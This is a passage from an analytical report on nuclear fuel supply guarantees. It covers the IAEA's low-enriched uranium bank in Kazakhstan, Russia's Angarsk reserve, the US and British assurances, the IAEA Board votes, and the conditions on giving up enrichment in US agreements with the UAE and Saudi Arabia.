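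The 90 tonnes is almost certainly the mass of the uranium, not of the hexafluoride. The bank's 60 cylinders are of a standard type, the 30B, which may hold at most 2,277 kg of hexafluoride. The IAEA describes all 60 as full, so together they hold about 137 tonnes of hexafluoride, which contains 92 tonnes of uranium. Ninety tonnes of hexafluoride would fill only 40 cylinders. It would also contain only 61 tonnes of uranium, or about 20 tonnes for each of the three reloads, which is less than the 24.3 tonnes that a large reactor typically uses in a year.

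### How a state would get the fuel

Suppose a country has one large reactor, and its supplier cancels the next delivery during a political quarrel. To draw on the bank, the country has to be a member of the IAEA. The bank does not cover commercial or technical failures, such as a price dispute or a breakdown at the supplier's plant. It also does not cover a supplier's refusal on non-proliferation grounds.

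The country then has to show that it cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or in any other way. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, because in a market with surplus capacity someone will usually sell at some price. The criteria Rauf lists don't specify how many refusals a country needs or how long it must search, so a government cannot know in advance when the IAEA will accept that it has tried everything.

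The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA must have concluded in its latest safeguards report that the country diverted none of its declared material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue about the country. The country does not need an Additional Protocol or have to renounce enrichment, and a state with its own enrichment plant could apply.

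India has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the bank could not supply Tarapur.

The condition about open safeguards issues leaves some room for politics, because a country is ineligible while the Board is considering an accusation against it. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, replies that a majority of the Board could throw out a spurious charge. That mainly protects countries with enough allies on the Board, and dismissing a charge might take several meetings.

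If the country meets the criteria, the IAEA's Director General decides whether to release the fuel, without another Board vote. This approval process is much shorter than the one for Tarapur's fuel in 1980.

The country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of replacing what it takes, so the bank can restock without donors subsidising the buyer. In 2015 Rauf expected the stock, including cylinders and transport packaging, to cost at least $130 million, which puts a reload at more than $40 million. The actual price would depend on the market at the time, and a crisis that left a country with no other supplier might well have raised it.

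The recipient country takes ownership of the LEU at the Ulba plant and is responsible for it from there, including for any nuclear accident on the way. The host agreement (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2016, *On the ratification of the Agreement*) requires the IAEA to give Kazakhstan a list of what it will export at least 90 days ahead, and details of transport and border crossings at least 30 days ahead. Orano's cylinders took more than four weeks to reach Ulba from France, and a delivery in the other direction would presumably take about as long. Some four months could therefore pass between the Director General's decision and the LEU's arrival at a fuel factory, unless the IAEA sent its notice while it was still examining the request. A reactor with fresh fuel can wait that long, but the LEU will arrive too late to prevent a shutdown if the operator was counting on the cancelled delivery for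 a refuelling next month.

### From hexafluoride to fuel assemblies

The bank guarantees only the supply of uranium hexafluoride. As Harvey notes, someone still has to turn it into fuel for the particular reactor, and the bank's rules do not oblige any company to do this.

The gap matters most when the supplier that has stopped deliveries also makes the assemblies. The country could have all the LEU it needs and still have no company able to make assemblies of the right design. The government of any replacement company would also have to allow the export, so it could stop a delivery that the IAEA had already approved.

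Stocking finished fuel assemblies instead would be complicated, because the bank would need a separate stock for every reactor design it wanted to cover, whereas almost any fabricator can start from uranium hexafluoride. Before the purchases, Rauf suggested stocking three levels of enrichment, from 1.6% to 4.95%, to serve as many kinds of reactor as possible.

Harvey favours extending the guarantees to fabrication, using a scheme Japan proposed in 2006. States would tell the IAEA what spare capacity they had at each stage of fuel production, and the agency would match it to a buyer in trouble. Harvey also sees a diplomatic advantage in including fabrication. Because fabrication plants cause little concern, the guarantee might look less like a device to keep countries away from enrichment.

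### The conditions on the fuel

The Board approved a model supply agreement together with the bank. Rauf lists its conditions, of which these are the main ones:

- The country may use the LEU only to make fuel for the power station that lost its supply, and the fuel has to stay there unless the IAEA agrees to another place.
- It may not enrich the LEU further, pass it on or re-export it without the IAEA's agreement.
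- It may store, reprocess or alter the LEU only on terms and in facilities agreed with the IAEA. The same applies to any plutonium that forms in the fuel, and to further material made from that plutonium.
- It may not use any of the LEU for weapons, for research on weapons or for any other military purpose.
- It must accept the IAEA's safeguards rights over the material, and any breach of the agreement can go to the UN Security Council.
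- It has to meet IAEA safety standards and protect the material against theft and sabotage.

The ban on further enrichment matters because a 30-tonne reload of 4% LEU would, by the earlier calculation, be enough for about 50 bombs if enriched further. The recipient might have the centrifuges to do this, since the bank does not require countries to give up enrichment.

Rauf considers these conditions more stringent than any country's export controls, while Harvey calls the standards a buyer has to accept "very basic". These judgements are compatible because the conditions closely control the delivered fuel, including the plutonium in it decades later, but apart from the safeguards requirement they don't restrict the rest of the country's nuclear programme. A country could use the bank's fuel in one reactor and build an enrichment plant nearby.

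### The dispute over consent rights

When a state exports uranium or enriches it for a customer, it often keeps consent rights, which let it approve or forbid what later happens to the material. People in the trade call these rights "flags", because they follow the material from owner to owner. One batch can carry several flags if different countries mined, converted and enriched it.

Flags help prevent proliferation in ordinary trade, but they could have made the bank useless. The bank is for a country whose suppliers refuse to deliver for political reasons. If those suppliers had sold the bank its LEU and kept the right to approve each transfer, they could have blocked the bank's deliveries too. In the earlier rule, p, the chance of a cutoff, would not have changed.

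In 2009 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, said the agency would buy low-enriched uranium (LEU) by open tender, and only from vendors willing to sell it without conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier states then argued that the IAEA should respect the obligations attached to the material, and therefore ask for their consent before delivering it. The agency's staff refused, pointing out that Russia had already let the IAEA pass on LEU from Russia's reserve at Angarsk under the agency's criteria alone.

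A broad reading of one clause in the model agreement could still bring back the suppliers' veto. The clause makes the LEU subject to whatever conditions the IAEA needs to meet its obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. According to Rauf, an internal note of February 2012 sets out a narrower reading, under which the agency would interpret any supplier's conditions in line with its Statute and release LEU to every state that met the Board's criteria. The note does not bind suppliers, however, and the contracts of sale matter more.

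Rauf advised the IAEA to buy directly from governments, partly because of the flags, which mark governments' rights over the material, but it bought from two companies. One of them, Kazatomprom, supplied uranium from Kazakhstan that a Russian plant had enriched, so at least two governments might have claimed rights over that part of the stock. The IAEA does not appear to have published how the contracts dealt with this. In 2015 Rauf complained that IAEA staff cited confidentiality when asked about procurement, and that the donors and the Board let them. He had helped to run the project earlier, so he was judging his successors. A government deciding whether to rely on the bank would want to read the contracts' clauses on these rights, because it is hard to judge a guarantee whose terms are unpublished.

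World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* reports a broader doubt from John Ritch, who headed the World Nuclear Association when the Board approved the bank. He said no one had described a case in which governments deny fuel to a country that keeps its commitments, but then supply that country through the IAEA. The bank's design partly addresses this doubt, because those governments have already given the money or sold the LEU, and the Director General can release it without asking them again. But the LEU still has to leave Kazakhstan and reach a fabricator.

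### The route out of Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan gave up most of its means of stopping a delivery. Under the host agreement, the low-enriched uranium belongs to the IAEA, and no Kazakh authority may search, requisition or confiscate it. Kazakhstan also promised not to obstruct its movement. Three arbitrators decide any dispute that the two sides cannot settle by negotiation.

Kazakhstan is landlocked, and Rauf wrote in 2015 that it depended on Russia to move its nuclear exports and imports overland. The nearest seaport he names is St Petersburg, several thousand kilometres away by rail. The IAEA therefore signed a transit agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, on 18 June 2015. Russia agreed to let the LEU through safely and on time, without interference, restrictions or taxes. The agreement is open-ended, according to its entry in FAOLEX, a UN database of laws (*Agreement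 between the Government of the Russian Federation and the International Atomic Energy Agency*). World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* reports that the Russian fuel company Tenex signed the transport contract in September 2018.

Both deliveries in 2019 depended on Russia. Orano's cylinders went by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan. Kazatomprom's came by train after enrichment in Russia. The IAEA also has a transit agreement with China and a contract with a Chinese transport company, but neither delivery went through China.

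Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, this dependence has become a more serious weakness. A buyer of Russian fuel now has reason to worry that a political dispute could interrupt its supply. If Russia cut that buyer off, the bank's usual delivery route would still run through Russia. Russia has promised not to interfere, but it might break that promise too. Even if it kept its promise, the buyer would need a shipping company and an insurer willing to use a Russian port. The alternative would be to ship through China, which means relying on China's goodwill and on a route the bank has never used.

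A country in a dispute with Western suppliers would have less to fear, because Russia would have little reason to stop the train carrying the fuel. The bank therefore protects better against a Western cutoff than a Russian one. The IAEA's rules give suppliers no veto, but Russia's location gives it something close to one.

### An unused bank

No country has drawn on the bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that the Ulba plant's spokeswoman confirmed the stock of 90 tonnes and that the plant has received no requests since the bank opened. The IAEA expected few requests, and a January 2010 memo by its staff described the bank as "designed to be used rarely", according to the Arms Control Association's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015).

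The bank is a form of insurance, so a lack of claims does not mean it has failed. Nor is it much evidence of whether the bank reassures anyone. It does suggest that the conditions for using the bank are rarely all met. Even after the invasion of Ukraine, utilities that could replace their Russian supplier had no claim on the bank, because it is a last resort.

The IAEA has to keep the stock ready in the meantime. LEU does not deteriorate in storage, but the cylinders need regular recertification to cross borders. If a cylinder degraded, someone would have to transfer its contents to another, which is one reason the agency wanted a host with an existing nuclear plant.

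The host agreement's first ten-year term ends in late January 2027. Both sides signed the agreement in August 2015, but the term began when it entered into force on 31 January 2017. It renews automatically for another ten years unless either side gives at least a year's notice. That deadline passed in January 2026, and neither side has announced that it gave notice. Interfax's *Kazakhstan, IAEA sign roadmap for long-term nuclear cooperation through 2036* (2026) reports that they signed the plan in May 2026. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal* reports that Kazakhstan has also come up as a possible custodian of Iran's enriched uranium. Renewal therefore looks very likely. If either side ever lets the agreement expire, the IAEA will have to find another host and pay to move the cylinders there.

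## What do the Angarsk reserve and the other guarantees offer?

Russia filled a reserve of LEU for the IAEA's members nearly nine years before the bank in Kazakhstan opened. It keeps the uranium at Angarsk in southern Siberia, on the same site as a company through which other states can buy a claim on Russian enrichment. The United States has its own reserve, while Britain offers only a promise about export licences, without a stock of uranium. A buyer that loses its supplier might turn to any of these, but would then depend on another government.

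### The reserve at Angarsk

Russia proposed the reserve in June 2007 and had fully stocked it by the end of November 2010. It could work quickly because it already had the uranium and the site, and it paid for everything itself. Anton Khlopkov, who directs a Moscow research centre on energy and security, writes in the 2011 volume edited by Yudin that the only capital cost was about $1 million for a storage building. The IAEA valued the uranium at roughly $250 million when it signed the agreement with Russia in March 2010. By that December the uranium was worth more than $300 million, according to the IAEA's *Russia Inaugurates World's First Low Enriched Uranium Reserve*.

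The IAEA's Board approved the Angarsk agreement in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. It provides for 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to between 2% and 4.95%. At least a third must be enriched to 4.95%, so a buyer that needs the highest level can count on only 40 tonnes.

As with the Kazakh bank, it is unclear whether the figure is the weight of the uranium or of the uranium hexafluoride. Harvey takes it as the weight of the hexafluoride, which would contain only 81 tonnes of uranium and make the reserve slightly smaller than the Kazakh bank. But Rosatom's head, Sergey Kiriyenko, told the IAEA's members that the reserve would be enough for two full loads of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Two loads would be hard to get even from 120 tonnes of uranium, and impossible from 81. If Kiriyenko was roughly right, the reserve is a third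 larger than the Kazakh bank and holds about five yearly reloads.

A state that wants the uranium applies to the IAEA. It must show that its supply has stopped for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, and meet much the same safeguards conditions as for the Kazakh bank. The standard of proof looks lower than the bank's, because the IAEA will consider a claim if there is prima facie evidence for it and no clear information against it. The criteria Khlopkov lists also do not separately require the state to have tried every other seller.

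Once the state has signed a supply agreement, the Director General notifies Russia, which has consented in advance. The Board does not vote. Russia must then issue the export licences and bring the uranium to the port of St Petersburg, where the IAEA takes ownership and immediately transfers it to the buyer. This minimises the agency's liability for accidents. The price follows the spot market, and the proceeds go towards refilling the reserve.

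Until that handover, Russia owns the uranium and keeps it on Russian territory. The IAEA has only a promise of delivery, and it can settle disputes with Russia only through consultation, whereas its agreement with Kazakhstan allows arbitration. Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice.

A Russian refusal would therefore defeat this guarantee completely, and Russia has shown that it will restrict uranium exports during a political conflict. It restricted exports to the United States in November 2024, according to the WISE Uranium Project, which tracks the industry. The reserve is most useful to a buyer that Western suppliers have cut off but is still on good terms with Moscow.

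Despite the war in Ukraine, Russia still maintains the reserve's 120 tonnes under IAEA safeguards, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. About six years after the reserve opened, a deputy head of Rosatom said it had come through Russia's difficulties with the West without "a single failure". But no state appears to have asked for a delivery, so only the storage has been tested. A delivery today would face the same shipping problems as one from Kazakhstan through Russia, because St Petersburg is the only port the agreement names. It would also need a bank willing to wire tens of millions of dollars to a Rosatom subsidiary on the day of the handover. Sanctions could obstruct the shipping or the payment even if Russia and the IAEA both honoured the agreement.

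### Shares in a company without centrifuges

The International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC) manages the reserve, but its main business is providing enrichment to its member states. Russia and Kazakhstan founded it in May 2007 as a joint-stock company, and Armenia and Ukraine joined later. A member state buys shares through a national company and in return gets a guaranteed quota of enrichment, a vote and dividends. Kudrik (2006), writing for the environmental group Bellona, reported that members also get information about production costs and pricing. Members may also pursue enrichment at home.

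The centre's members get no access to Russian centrifuges, because Article 9 of the founding agreement forbids Russia to transfer enrichment technology or equipment to the centre or its members, "both in aggregate or in parts". Russia also keeps at least half of the shares plus one.

The centre owns no enrichment plant, which Khlopkov considers its most serious shortcoming. It started with a reservation of 600,000 of the neighbouring Angarsk plant's 2.6 million SWU a year. A 10% shareholder could claim 60,000 SWU a year, about half of what one large reactor needs. Kazakhstan paid 2.6 million roubles, or roughly $100,000, for its 10% stake. Members still pay market prices for the enrichment, so their shares only give them high priority for supply.

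The centre seems to have had few users in its early years. By February 2011 it had completed one delivery, a trial shipment in December 2008 to a customer it did not name. Kazakhstan had no power reactors to fuel, and Ukraine's quota would have covered only a few per cent of the needs of its 15 reactors.

The centre's website still lists all four members, according to the World Nuclear Association. In the last full breakdown, from 2011, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had 10% each and another 10% was planned for Armenia, which would leave Russia with 70%. CSIS's *Kazakhstan's Emerging Civilian Nuclear Energy Industry* confirms that the Kazakh state company Kazatomprom has kept its 10%. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020) explains that Kazatomprom sold nearly all of its half of a different, commercial venture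 with a similar name, the Uranium Enrichment Centre. The sale brought in €90 million.

Ukraine's membership survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Three years later, the centre's director was planning a new three-year contract for Ukrainian uranium, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia, Ukraine plan to sign new contract on uranium supplies*. The full-scale invasion in 2022 left the membership with no practical use. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia power station, which has six of Ukraine's 15 reactors, in early March. A week later Ukraine's nuclear operator, Energoatom, stopped buying Russian fuel (Interfax's *Ukraine stops buying Russian nuclear fuel* (2022)). In August the government ended its 1993 nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia (Rubryka's *Ukraine terminates cooperation with Russia in nuclear power sector* (2022)). In August 2025 it imposed sanctions on Rosatom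 and its foreign network (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukraine imposes sanctions against Rosatom and its global infrastructure* (2025)).

Ukraine does not appear to have formally given up its shares, but it can hardly exercise them. The centre did not have to break any promise for this to happen, because a claim on output is worthless to a state that can no longer deal with the country where the plant is.

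Ukraine benefited from already having other suppliers. Energoatom had worked with Urenco since 2009, and Westinghouse's Swedish factory could make the fuel assemblies, according to World Nuclear News' *UK to guarantee enriched uranium supplies to Ukraine*. In November 2023 Energoatom (2023) announced a contract with Urenco for enriched uranium until 2035.

The centre's founding agreement runs for ten years at a time. The current term ends in August 2027 and will renew automatically unless Russia or Kazakhstan has given a year's notice.

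### The American reserve

The American Assured Fuel Supply is a reserve of LEU that contractors made from surplus weapons uranium for the US Department of Energy. The department committed 17.4 tonnes of HEU to the project, according to Kudrik. A plant blends down HEU by mixing it with uranium that contains much less uranium-235 until the mixture is suitable for reactors. One tonne of uranium enriched to 90%, mixed with natural uranium, makes about 21 tonnes enriched to 4.95%.

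The surplus material was less enriched than that on average, and the department used part of the product to pay for the processing. About 230 tonnes of LEU remained for the reserve, which Rauf dates to August 2011. That amount is enough for more than nine yearly reloads of a large reactor and exceeds the Russian and IAEA stocks combined.

The United States owns the uranium, stores it at home and decides who gets it. The IAEA has no part in the decision. The reserve could therefore help a foreign buyer that Russia had cut off, but not one that Washington wanted to pressure. An export would also need a licence under the law that delayed fuel for Tarapur.

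American utilities might want the same uranium. In the Nuclear Fuel Security Act, passed in December 2023, Congress told the department to expand the programme so that domestically produced uranium would be available in a supply disruption. The programme therefore still exists, but its purpose is now closer to protecting American reactors, many of which have relied on Russian enrichment. If Russian deliveries stopped altogether, foreign applicants would compete for the stock with those reactors, and American reactors had priority in the 1974 shortage.

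### The British promise

Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance, first called an "enrichment bond", is meant to prevent a government from cutting off a buyer by refusing an export licence when the enrichment company wants to deliver. The IAEA's Board approved the design in March 2011. The supplier government, the buyer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement in advance. The supplier government commits to license the export if the IAEA's Director General certifies that the buyer's country belongs to the NPT and meets the same safeguards conditions as for the Kazakh bank.

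This settles in advance when a supplier may refuse. The talks of the 1980s failed over this question. The buyer may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the supplier's consent, and if it breaks the terms, the supplier can ask for the uranium back.

The arrangement costs almost nothing because it requires no stockpile. Without one, it cannot help if an enrichment plant breaks down or has sold all its output, or if the operator does not want to supply the customer. A British promise also covers only exports from Britain, not those from Urenco's plants in other countries.

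Harvey points out that no court could punish a supplier that broke the bond. The deterrent is embarrassment, since a government that refused a buyer with an IAEA certificate would struggle to claim it was acting against proliferation. That might be enough in a minor dispute, but in a serious one a government may not mind everyone knowing that its refusal is political. Parliament could also override the promise with a new law, much as Congress did in 1978.

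Britain has since helped Ukraine pay for nuclear fuel. In June 2026 the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) announced a British loan guarantee of £210 million to support two years' supply of enriched uranium from Urenco. Ukraine already had a willing supplier and an exporting government willing to license the sale, but it had difficulty paying, which none of the fuel guarantees covers.

### Two plans that nobody built

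In June 2006 six countries that sell enrichment (Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States) proposed a joint system with several tiers. Buyers would rely on the ordinary market first. If a supplier stopped deliveries for political reasons, the buyer could go to the IAEA, which would check the buyer's record and help it find a replacement. Suppliers would have agreed beforehand to stand in for one another. If they also failed to deliver, the buyer could draw on LEU that governments held in reserve.

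The second tier would have been valuable to a state with many reactors, because working enrichment plants can keep supplying it after any stockpile has run out. It would have protected the buyer against one hostile supplier, but not against all six acting together. Yudin reports that some states without enrichment suspected that the various guarantee schemes were an attempt to create a cartel. This plan gave them some reason for suspicion, because the guarantors were also the main sellers. The plan was also meant for buyers that did not enrich uranium themselves.

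Governments later built reserves like those in the last tier, and the British promise removes one obstacle to finding a replacement supplier. But no enrichment company has a standing duty to take over another's customers.

Germany wanted the enrichment plant itself to be outside national control. Under a plan it detailed in 2008, a state would cede administrative and sovereign rights over a piece of land to the IAEA. The agency would license and inspect the plant there and control its exports. Interested states would set up a company to run the plant, and an existing enrichment firm would supply the centrifuges without revealing how they worked. The agency's Board would write the rules for deliveries, and the Director General would apply them.

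Such a plant could keep producing, unlike a fuel bank, and no host government could refuse an export licence, unlike at Angarsk. But the surrounding country could still close its roads and railways, and the centrifuge supplier could withhold spare parts.

Cost was another obstacle. At the American centrifuge projects' cost of $600 to $900 per SWU, building a plant with the 600,000 SWU of capacity that the IUEC reserved at Angarsk would have cost $360 million to $540 million. Russia avoided this expense by using a plant it already had. Harvey also expected the Board to argue at length over whether the IAEA, which inspects enrichment plants, should be responsible for one.

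### The guarantees compared

The last column of the table lists those who could stop a delivery in practice, whether or not they have a right to.

| Guarantee | Owner | Host | Stock | Trigger | Who decides | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank | IAEA | Kazakhstan | 90 t of LEU | Political cutoff, with no other source | Director General | Transit states, mainly Russia |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia, until handover | Russia | 120 t of LEU | Political cutoff | Director General | Russia |
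| IUEC | Member states' companies, with a Russian majority | Russia | None of its own; a claim on enrichment | A member's order | The company | Russia |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | United States | United States | About 230 t of LEU at the start | Supply disruption | US government | United States |
| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | No stock to own | None | None | Risk that Britain blocks an export | Director General certifies; Britain licenses | Britain, by breaking its promise |
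| Six-country plan (not built) | Supplier governments | Supplier states | Reserves in the last tier | Political cutoff | IAEA assesses; suppliers deliver | The suppliers, acting together |
| German plan (not built) | A multinational company, under IAEA control | Land ceded to the IAEA | Continuous production | Rules set by the Board | Director General | The surrounding state; the centrifuge supplier |

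A state could rely on several of these guarantees together, as long as a single dispute did not make them all unavailable. A dispute with the United States would not close the Angarsk reserve, and Britain could still license an export to a state that had fallen out with Russia. But the Kazakh bank, the Angarsk reserve and the British guarantee all exclude a state while the IAEA's Board is considering a safeguards issue about it. That state would lose access to all three at once, even if the accusation later proved unfounded, and ordinary suppliers would probably hesitate to sell to it too.

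The guarantees therefore lower p, the chance of a cutoff, for a state with a clean record that has a dispute with one supplier. They do much less for a state already under suspicion, even though an enrichment plant there would worry other governments the most.

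## Which offers asked states to give up enrichment, and who accepted?

A state does not have to give up enrichment to use the IAEA's fuel bank. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* quotes the document behind the Board's December 2010 decision, under which a state's right to receive low-enriched uranium "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle, and its right to build or expand its own plants "shall remain intact".

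Several offers in the 2000s asked buyers to renounce enrichment on their own territory. The United States has also included this commitment in a few of its bilateral agreements, most famously with the United Arab Emirates.

### How the condition appeared and disappeared

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for a fresh look at multilateral control of the fuel cycle. Yudin quotes his later description of three steps. Governments would set up a system to assure fuel supply, then put all new enrichment and reprocessing plants under multilateral control, and eventually do the same with existing national plants. States that already had plants would therefore also have lost exclusive control of them. In 2005 an IAEA expert group identified sensitive stages of the fuel cycle, which also applied to every country: making fresh fuel, handling material that could go into a weapon,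 and disposing of used fuel.

President Bush's proposal of February 2004 would instead have let states with working enrichment and reprocessing plants keep them, while preventing other states from ever buying one. He offered fuel to states that renounced both technologies, and asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse the equipment to any state without a "full-scale, functioning" plant. Bush argued that peaceful nuclear energy requires neither technology, which is true for a single buyer as long as someone else enriches. Members of the suppliers' group and many buyers opposed the plan. At the NPT's 2005 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing states, complained of "undue restrictions" on nuclear exports to them.

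The condition nevertheless spread to other plans. The Bush administration's Global Nuclear Energy Partnership at first divided the world into "fuel cycle states" and "reactor states". The six-country plan for back-up supply and a similar plan from the World Nuclear Association also required buyers to forgo sensitive plants.

NTI's 2006 offer, which led to the bank in Kazakhstan, was more ambiguous. Laura Holgate, then an NTI vice president, told the IAEA's members that the reserve was for countries that had chosen to rely on foreign fuel "and therefore have no indigenous enrichment facilities", but said in the same speech that nothing in the proposal would limit any nation's rights. Both statements could be true if a state had to lack an enrichment plant only when it applied for fuel. But a government thinking of building one later would have wondered whether it would lose its access.

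In March 2009 the World Nuclear Association announced that it had dropped the requirement to give up enrichment. That month NTI's Charles Curtis also said that countries would not have to set aside their enrichment programmes, although NTI had originally envisioned that they would (Digges, 2009, *International nuclear fuel bank reaches needed amount in contributions to move forward*). By 2010 only the six-country plan still explicitly contained the condition, and nobody had implemented that plan. ElBaradei had concluded that a mechanism that "smacks of inequality or dependency will never get off the ground".

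### What developing states objected to

Developing states still objected after the condition was dropped. In June 2009 ElBaradei asked the Board to let him prepare a detailed plan for a fuel bank by September, and they blocked him. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009) reports that they refused to support anything that might "endanger their inalienable and sovereign right" to their own fuel cycle. They believed that Article IV of the NPT already gave them this right. In their view, a scheme that rewarded states for not using it would turn the right into a privilege that suppliers could grant or withhold. India reportedly led the opposition, although it had never joined the NPT and so had no rights under Article IV.

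Yudin writes that states without enrichment also suspected an attempt to extend the NPT's division between states to civil technology. The treaty separates five recognised nuclear powers from everyone else, and many governments accept this only because the five promised to work towards disarmament. The states had some grounds for their suspicion, since the phrase "reactor states" came from Washington and almost every proposal came from a current or potential supplier.

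This led to suspicion of a cartel. About a third of the 30 countries with nuclear power stations enriched their own uranium at the time, and Digges observes that they had a commercial reason to welcome a bank that might keep out competitors. Being kept out would probably have done a newcomer little financial harm, because a new plant would most likely have lost money. But customers would still have benefited from more sellers, even if they never intended to sell enriched uranium themselves.

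Another objection was that someone has to judge whether a state's record is good enough for it to receive fuel, and politics could influence that judgement. In 2006, Holgate asked whether the Board, the Director General or a panel of arbitrators should decide, and suggested that new methods might be needed to keep politics out of the decision. The criteria were also disputed. The six-country plan and the early British proposal both made an Additional Protocol a condition, although the NPT does not require one and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria had refused to sign one. These governments saw a guarantee with that condition as a way to rewrite the treaty without negotiating. Yudin advised leaving the condition out, and the IAEA did so when it designed the bank.

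Supporters replied that states could still enrich uranium if they wanted to, and that the bank would give states that preferred to buy fuel something to fall back on. When governments objected to the word "sensitive", the IAEA's staff pointed out that the Board itself had earlier classified enrichment and reprocessing as "sensitive technological areas" in its rules on technical aid. NTI's Corey Hinderstein thought this argument over a word had lost touch with reality. She accepted that a state may acquire the technology with no bad intentions, but said that a later government might misuse it or that it might be exported to someone who would.

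The supporters were right on the legal point, because the 2010 text takes no right away from anyone. But the critics had also objected to any attempt to discourage a peaceful technology, and the bank was meant to discourage enrichment. On the day of the vote, NTI's Sam Nunn warned of a tipping point if every country interested in nuclear energy also chose to enrich, and welcomed the bank as an alternative. States kept the right to enrich, but it was difficult to use because the main exporters had been restricting sales of enrichment technology since 1977. The text worked as a compromise because governments could support it for different reasons. A State Department official told Horner that non-proliferation was paramount for the United States, while some other countries saw the bank as an "insurance policy".

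### The two votes

The IAEA's Board usually decides by consensus. On 27 November 2009, however, Russia asked for a vote on its Angarsk reserve and won it by 23 to 8, with 3 abstentions. The bank passed on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions. The tallies are not official, but Horner collected them from diplomats and press reports. These are the countries that opposed, abstained or stayed away from choice in at least one of the votes:

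| Country | Angarsk reserve, 2009 | IAEA bank, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Against | Abstained |
| Brazil | Against | Abstained |
| Cuba | Against | Not on the Board |
| Ecuador | Not on the Board | Abstained |
| Egypt | Against | Not on the Board |
| India | Abstained | For |
| Kenya | Abstained | For |
| Malaysia | Against | Not on the Board |
| Pakistan | Against | Did not vote |
| South Africa | Against | Abstained |
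| Tunisia | Not on the Board | Abstained |
| Turkey | Abstained | Not on the Board |
| Venezuela | Against | Abstained |

(Azerbaijan missed the 2009 vote but later said it would have voted in favour.)

None of the eight countries that voted against Angarsk in 2009 voted for or against the bank about a year later. Three had left the Board, four abstained and Pakistan took no part. Better wording explains only some of the drop in opposition, because the Angarsk resolution had already promised that Article IV rights "will in no way be affected". Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* reports that the countries that withheld support in 2009 still feared those rights would be eroded. Some also felt that Russia had rushed them. Before the second vote, the United States lobbied hard, and friendlier states replaced several strong opponents on the Board.

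India's change was the most striking. It explained its vote for the bank by saying it would like to take part in such schemes "as a supplier state". It was not eligible to receive fuel from the bank in any case. An American official attributed the vote to closer nuclear relations between the two countries, which had been working since 2005 to ease the restrictions on trade with India.

Several of the remaining critics were not potential customers either. Brazil, whose reasons a later section covers, had an enrichment programme, and so did Argentina. South Africa used to have one, as Trend notes, and Pakistan enriches uranium and has nuclear weapons. Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, which hoped to build their first power reactors, voted for the bank. Iran had no seat on the Board, but its envoy called the bank "a new problem" (quoted in Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*).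 So the votes are poor evidence of whether the guarantee appealed to the newcomers it was meant for. The loudest objections came mostly from states that had or wanted an enrichment industry, which a stock of fuel could not have replaced.

### What the Emirates accepted

No multilateral scheme has ever got a state to renounce enrichment, but the United States has done so through bilateral agreements. American law requires a nuclear cooperation agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel there. These are called "123 agreements", after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act.

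The United Arab Emirates announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium at home. Its 123 agreement, which took effect in December 2009, legally bound it not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory. It also accepted the Additional Protocol (ANS's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*). American politicians still call this combination the "gold standard". Congressman Brad Sherman demanded the same terms for Saudi Arabia in 2026 (WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*).

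In return, the United Arab Emirates gained access to American nuclear technology. Later that month, it chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah, west of Abu Dhabi. The agreement still mattered because the reactors' design included American technology. All four reactors now produce electricity.

A minute attached to the Emirates' agreement also provides that its terms shall be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If one of those states gets a better agreement, the Emirates can ask for the details and for consultations on amending its own, but the clause does not guarantee an amendment.

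Taiwan made a similar binding commitment in its 123 agreement of 2014. Few others have done so, and American negotiators have concluded agreements without that commitment when the other side would not accept it.

### Saudi Arabia's better terms

Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment, although it had said in a 2008 memorandum with the United States that it intended to buy fuel on the international market and not pursue sensitive technology. By 2019 its energy minister said the kingdom wanted "the full cycle", and in 2023 he said it intended to make LEU from its own uranium (Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*). ThePrint reports that talks with Washington dragged on for years because the Saudis resisted American terms that would have ruled out enrichment and reprocessing.

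The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement on 22 July 2026, together with a bilateral safeguards agreement (U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). Saudi Arabia does not give up enrichment in the 123 agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the agreement could lead to enrichment of up to 20%, possibly with American technology. By the earlier calculation, enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

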